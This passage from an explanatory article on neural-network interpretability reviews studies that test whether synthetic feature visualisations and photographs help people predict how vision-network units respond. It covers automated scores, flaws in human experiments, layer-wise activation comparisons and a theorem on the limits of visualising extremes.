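p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of test photographs. If, in one pair, *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong set and 0.30 to the weak set, and *q*⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, the bracket is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.40. With α = 1/0.16 = 6.25, *p* is 0.92.

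(The paper gives α as 0.16, but this is probably the number the program divides by. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the score to 0.65. The paper reports scores of 0.99.)

For individual units, the score's correlation with the human results from the 2023 study was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to choose the untested units predicted to be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did better on the units with high scores than on those with low scores, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.85.

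Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units with scores near chance. Scores were higher in wider layers. They also varied with depth, dipping early, then generally rising before falling again near the end. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers found no systematic difference between a network's own units and features from sparse autoencoders.

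The program's only information about the network is which images excite the unit. It only checks whether the strongly activating images look alike and differ from the weakly activating ones. Since this predicts human performance almost as well as the data allow, people may be solving the task in much the same way. If so, a high score is evidence that the unit's extreme images have a visible theme, but it doesn't show that anyone knows what causes the activation.

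The scores during training fit this interpretation. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. The average score rose to around 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple colours and shapes and later replaces them with features that are harder to recognise. If so, less accurate networks may score higher partly because their units detect simpler things.

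A single score also can't distinguish a unit with no theme from one with two clear themes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces one automated measure of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another of whether they show several distinct things. It compares both measures with people's judgements in user studies.

### Finding the answer by elimination

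More recent work found a flaw in the two-photograph task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. They kept the weakly activating images. Participants should have scored at chance, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

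Participants could choose the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' earlier experiments said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The automated score compares photographs with the same two sets of images, so elimination can raise it too.

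The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50 gains 23 points over its new baseline and ViT-B/32 gains 26, which reverses their order. The reversal is uncertain because each baseline has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the original scores have margins of error too. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is more certain, because it also appeared when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, so that participants could not answer by elimination.

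### Tests of newer methods

Most of these comparisons used the Fourier method, so newer synthetic images might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares MACO with the Fourier method and with no images in a version of the covered-photograph task. Fel and colleagues reported that MACO helped people more than the Fourier method did in this test. The Fourier images were not significantly better than no images, which is a worse result than in 2021, perhaps because the test used three other networks and the Fourier method had been tuned on GoogLeNet. Making irrelevant parts of the MACO images transparent made no significant difference.

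The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to interpret. If the published coefficients are differences in log odds, as is usual for right-or-wrong answers, the odds of a correct prediction were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for the vision transformer. None of the groups saw photographs as reference images, so the experiment can't show whether MACO images would help people more than photographs.

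Studies of newer methods have mostly tested whether people understand the images, rather than whether the images help them predict a filter's behaviour. Examples include the user studies of VITAL by Görgün and colleagues and the clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected for their diffusion method in 2026. Zhou and colleagues also asked raters to describe what each set of images had in common, and the descriptions varied least for the diffusion images (0.25, compared with 0.29 for MACO). Agreement is a good sign, but the diffusion model's strong prior could also produce it.

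Colin and colleagues developed two tests in which people can't find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The explanation for each feature consists of a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and nine heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs.

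The score for a click is 50 if the activation there equals the average over the photograph, and 100 if it is the highest in the photograph. Between these points, the score depends on the activation's rank. For example, if the average lies at the 70th percentile of the photograph's activations and the click lands at the 85th, the score is 75, because the 85th percentile is halfway between the 70th and the 100th.

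The study covered six vision transformers, used sparse-autoencoder features instead of single units, and analysed responses from 377 people.

| Network | Training | Click score | Confidence in description (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
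| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 3.68 |

All the scores are well above 50, so people had learned something that carried over to new photographs. But they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. This is a reason to distrust studies that measure only how clear people find an explanation.

The networks trained without class labels scored lower than the ViT-B of the same size, but performance on other tasks didn't explain the difference. Features that were active in a small area tended to be easier to interpret. Everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the results don't show what the synthetic image contributed. The heatmaps probably helped most with the clicking task, since they show where a feature is active.

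### The case for synthetic images

Synthetic images improved people's predictions in both the two-photograph task and the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, so their defenders can argue that the images reveal something about the channel.

*Feature Visualization* recommended looking at synthetic images alongside photographs rather than alone, and the combination might reveal more than either. The 2021 experiment gives some evidence against this, because the group that saw both kinds did no better than the others. However, that group still saw only nine images, so each synthetic image took the place of a photograph. A fairer test would add synthetic images to a full set of photographs and measure any improvement.

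The covered-photograph task may also be too crude to detect the advantage that defenders claim. A 90×90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a 224×224-pixel image, so it often hides a dog's eyes, snout and fur together. Learning from the synthetic images that the channel responds only to snouts would then help a participant little. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

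These are good reasons to run better experiments, but they don't include a case in which synthetic images helped people more than photographs did. One experiment could use the GoogLeNet channel whose top photographs show baseballs, though it may be responding to stripes. Some participants would see only the photographs, and others would also see the synthetic images. Both groups would then predict how the channel responds to plain white balls and to striped objects. If synthetic images isolate what causes the channel to respond, the second group should predict better.

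## Testing whether synthetic images reveal how photographs are processed

In the experiments with people, synthetic images never helped more than photographs did, possibly because a network processes the two kinds of image differently. A synthetic image might strongly excite the "cat" output unit without producing the activations that photographs of cats produce in earlier layers. It would then show one way to excite the unit, but not how photographs excite it.

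### Activations that no photograph produces

Synthetic images often activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured the difference in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. Their method uses a generator to produce 20 images, records the unit's activation for each, and uses the results to choose the next 20. Because this search needs no gradient, it suits recordings from living neurons, where none is available.

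The best of about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced an activation of 40.55 in the output unit for "goldfish". After 500 rounds, the best generated image reached 72.42, 1.8 times as high. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the comparison for 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the generated images tended to produce higher activations than the best photograph, and both exceptions were early layers. So even a strong image prior like a generator doesn't keep activations within the range that photographs produce.

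The gap seems to be smaller in networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that the two ranges were closer in a ResNet-50 trained this way, and that some units responded slightly more strongly to a photograph than to their own synthetic image. This may help explain why synthetic images were more useful to people for such a network than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

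Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found a larger gap in a model of the human brain that predicts brain-scan responses from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video. They optimised a still image to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds mainly to faces, relative to the rest of the cortex. The predicted response was 0.339 for the optimised image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face and −0.020 for random noise. Neither model is a convolutional classifier, and Bladon and Bent did not measure anyone's brain.

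The predicted response to the optimised image was therefore about four times the predicted response to the photograph, but this figure is rough. The predictions are relative to an average of zero, and the factor is 3.6 if the response to noise is used as the baseline instead. Bladon and Bent also used only one photograph, which they had not selected for a strong response, whereas Xiao and Kreiman compared their images with the best of 1.4 million. All five optimisation runs produced facial features, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

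A synthetic image of an exaggerated goldfish could activate the unit more strongly than any photograph of a real one and still show correctly what the unit responds to, so a very high activation is not in itself a defect. To find out whether the image is accurate in this way, researchers have to examine what happens in the layers before the unit.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, using images made with the Fourier method. They chose units in the output layer because each of these has a known class. The procedure was:

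1. Choose ten classes at random and synthesise ten images for each class's output unit.
2. Pass these images through the network, along with photographs of the same classes that the network classifies correctly.
3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for two images. It is 1 if both images put the layer's units in the same order, from least to most active, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
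4. Average the correlations separately for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a synthetic image with a photograph of its class.

They then put the result for each layer on a common scale:

$$
\text{score}=\frac{r_{\text{synthetic}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}
$$

The score is 1 if a synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them as much as photographs of other classes do. Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of an airplane, and 0.22 between a synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat. The score is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

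The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture of a cat can have unusual colours and edges. But the low scores extended well beyond those layers, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good synthetic cat should at least produce typical activations where the network responds to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

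### Other possible reasons for a low score

The result is good evidence that these synthetic images produce unusual activations, but it does not establish the broader conclusion. The score can be 0 even if the synthetic image contains the features that lead the network to output "cat".

One possible cause is the layout of the image. The comparison covers every unit separately (802,816 in the largest layer), so it depends on where each channel is active as well as which channels are active. Photographs tend to show one object near the centre, while the Fourier method tends to scatter fragments over the whole image. This difference would lower the correlation even if the same channels responded. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

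The comparison also weights every unit equally. A photograph of a cat on a sofa activates many units that respond to the sofa and have little effect on the "cat" output. A synthetic image without a sofa would score as less similar because it doesn't activate those units, even though they hardly matter to the output. Comparing the units' contributions to the output, as Melander and colleagues did when they grouped channels, would test more directly whether the two images excite the output in the same way.

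In early layers, the score can also be unstable. If photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.22 and photographs of different classes 0.20, a change of 0.02 in the correlation for synthetic images moves the score from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, which reduces the instability but doesn't remove it.

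They tested whether unfamiliar images in general would get low scores by replacing the photographs in the two baselines with photographs from NINCO, a collection that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. But this test compares unfamiliar photographs with each other. The equivalent test for synthetic images would compare two of the same class, and their similarity could also be high.

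The experiment tested one method on only the output units of one network. Hidden units, the main interest in research on deep filters, have no known class, so it is less clear which photographs their synthetic images should resemble.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison on InceptionV1 with a different measure of correlation, and ordinary synthetic images again did badly. The paper also introduced a method that did much better. The program starts from a photograph *x*₀ instead of noise and maximises

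$$
a(x)-\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert
$$

where *a* is the target activation, *h* lists the activations in an early layer, and λ sets how strongly the program holds the image near the photograph. With λ = 0, the image drifts away from the photograph and ends up much like an ordinary synthetic image. If λ is very large, the image hardly changes.

The program measures the distance in an early layer because distance in pixels allows faint patterns to spread over the background. For example, an image with alternating stripes of dark grey and slightly lighter grey differs from a plain image of either grey in only half its pixels, so it is closer in pixels to each plain image than they are to each other. In an early layer full of edge filters, the striped image is far from both plain images, so the penalty discourages the stripes.

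The test used 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. With a moderate λ, the altered photographs' activations were even more similar to those of other photographs in the class than the unaltered photographs' activations were to each other. The paper calls such images "super-natural", but an image could do this without being especially natural. Suppose a quarter of the variation in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern shared by the whole class and the rest is unique to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25. An image that produced only the shared pattern would have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with each of them.

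Natural activations also don't guarantee a correct explanation. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to excite the "school bus" output, the program added bus-like features, although the original photograph inhibited that output. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend hiding the changes wherever the original photograph did not contribute to the activation. In a test with people, participants were correct 58.4% of the time with the altered photographs and 55.9% with top photographs.

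Geirhos and colleagues give another example of a misleading image that would pass their test. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass could get a high score even for a unit that responds only to the grass.

Görgün and colleagues gave synthetic images of class units back to the network used to produce them and recorded how often it chose the intended class. For many images, it did not. This test is simpler than the layer-by-layer comparison, which they did not run on VITAL.

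| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L-32 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 24.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 89.6% |

An image can strongly excite its own class unit and still fail this test if it excites another class's unit even more. The low figure for MACO is surprising, since other networks recognised most of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues made for a ResNet. The results probably depend a lot on how researchers implement and tune the method.

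Görgün and colleagues also mapped the activations in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The Fourier images for all five breeds clustered together, away from the photographs, while each VITAL image fell among the photographs of its breed. The VITAL result is partly by design, because VITAL matches the activations that photographs produce. But it ignores the positions of those activations, so its images could still score low in a comparison that includes position.

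### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better methods might bring the activations closer to those for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also asked, more generally, whether knowing the image that excites a unit most can guarantee correct predictions about other images.

They treat the unit as a function *f* that gives each image a value between 0 and 1. Each image is a list of *d* pixel values, also between 0 and 1. They define a visualisation as the function's lowest and highest points together with its values there:

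$$
\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\;x_{\max},\;f_{\min},\;f_{\max})
$$

This is generous, because a real program may not find the true maximum. Given a new image *x*, the user then tries to make one of three predictions, from the hardest to the easiest:

- the exact value of *f*(*x*);
- the value of *f*(*x*) to within a chosen error ε;
- whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let *x* be the pixel's brightness, and compare two units:

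$$
f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=0.01x+99\max(0,\;x-0.99)
$$

The second unit rises very slowly up to 0.99 and then follows a steep straight line to 1.

| Brightness *x* | *f*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest value, 0, for a black pixel and their highest, 1, for a white one, so their visualisations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, *f* outputs 0.9, close to its maximum, while *g* outputs 0.009, close to its minimum. A user who has only the visualisation can't accurately predict both outputs, even in this simple case. Guessing the midpoint would be wrong by about 0.45 for either unit.

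The theorem generalises this example. Let *D* be any rule for turning a visualisation into predictions. For every function *f* in certain classes, there is another function *f*′ in the same class with the same visualisation, for which the largest error is at least half the range:

$$
\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}
$$

A user who always guesses the midpoint of the range is wrong by at most half the range, and knowing where the extremes are does not improve this guarantee. The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. Halfway between the lowest and highest points, one function is still at the minimum and the other has already reached the maximum, so any single prediction there must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

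The table shows which predictions a visualisation can guarantee if the user also knows what kind of function the unit computes.

| What the user knows about the function | Exact value | Value within ε | Closer to highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| it is a neural network | no | no | no |
| it is a neural network that fits some set of data as well as possible | no | no | no |
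| its slope never exceeds a known limit *L* | no | no | only for small *L* |
| it consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | no | no | no |
| it never changes direction (monotonic) | no | no | no |
| it is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | no | no | no |
| it is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | no | no | no |
| it is linear plus a constant, with one input | yes | yes | yes |
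| it is constant | yes | yes | yes |

The functions *f* and *g* are both monotonic, convex, and piecewise linear, so knowing any of these properties wouldn't help to tell them apart. A limit on the slope could help. If the user knew that the slope never exceeds 1, *f* would be the only function that could get from 0 to 1 over this distance. The slope of *g* reaches 99. For a limit of 2 or more, the paper's proof applies again and the guarantee no longer holds.

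The answer for linear functions with several inputs is "no" here, although activation maximisation recovered a linear filter earlier, because the two results constrain the image differently. Suppose that an image has two pixels, each limited to values from 0 to 1, and a unit has its lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and its highest, 1, at (1, 0). The unit could be computing *x*₁ or 1 − *x*₂, which give 1 and 0 for the image (1, 1). If the image has a fixed norm instead of a limit on each pixel, the highest point lies in the direction of the weights, and the two extreme values determine the size of the weights and the constant, so the user could predict every value exactly. Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the limits on pixels or adding a penalty can make linear functions predictable in this way.

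### Whether trained filters behave like the counterexamples

The theorem shows that predictions from synthetic images cannot be guaranteed correct, not that they are usually wrong or that filters in trained networks behave like *g*. On a conference poster about the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describe feature visualisations as "provably unable to reliably predict even simple function behavior". This is true only if "reliably" means with a guarantee for every function in the class.

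The row about networks that fit their data is also weaker than it sounds. The proof relies on freely chosen data from which a network would learn the required counterexample, so it shows nothing specific about networks trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis. They point out that the counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does.

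In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images helped participants predict which of two photographs would excite a channel more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images can work for the filters that training produces and fail for other functions. However, accuracy fell almost to chance when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used photographs that produced less extreme activations. People found it hard to predict a filter's behaviour away from its extremes, which is also what the theorem is about.

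To measure activation between two peaks, Xiao and Kreiman ran their program twice on the same unit from different starting points and gradually blended the codes of the two resulting images. In the later layers, the activation dipped in the middle, but the blended images still excited the units much more than most ImageNet photographs did. A unit like *g*, which is almost inactive just beside its peak, would have behaved very differently. The test covers only images that the generator can produce between two peaks, so it gives little information about ordinary photographs.

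The theorem also suggests that units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human accuracy scores. They started activation maximisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People were more accurate on units whose gradient turned less at the start (correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole run, and another measure of linearity showed no relationship with accuracy (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, which seems right given that only one of several measures predicted accuracy.

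The argument about extremes applies equally to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can have the same five or ten top images and differ everywhere else. The theorem is therefore a reason to look at images from the whole range of a channel's activations, not a reason to prefer top photographs to synthetic images.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also recommend combining synthetic images with photographs and other methods, and testing every new visualisation method with the layer-by-layer comparison.

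The advice is sound, although the theorem alone is a weak reason to follow it. A synthetic image can suggest an explanation that nobody would have thought of, as with the flowers that activated a dog-face channel or the missing bird in the captioning network. Even an unnatural image can be useful for this, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent testing it.

Checking feature visualisations against photographs matters most when someone has a reason to hide what a network does. The network's owner can alter the visualisations without noticeably changing how the network behaves on photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

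Synthetic images can refute some claims about what excites a channel. For example, a synthetic image that strongly excites a channel without showing a dog's face disproves the claim that only a dog's face can excite it, however strange the image looks. But it doesn't disprove the narrower claim that no photograph without a dog's face excites the channel. To test that, the next step is to find such a photograph with the same feature as the synthetic image and measure the channel's activation.
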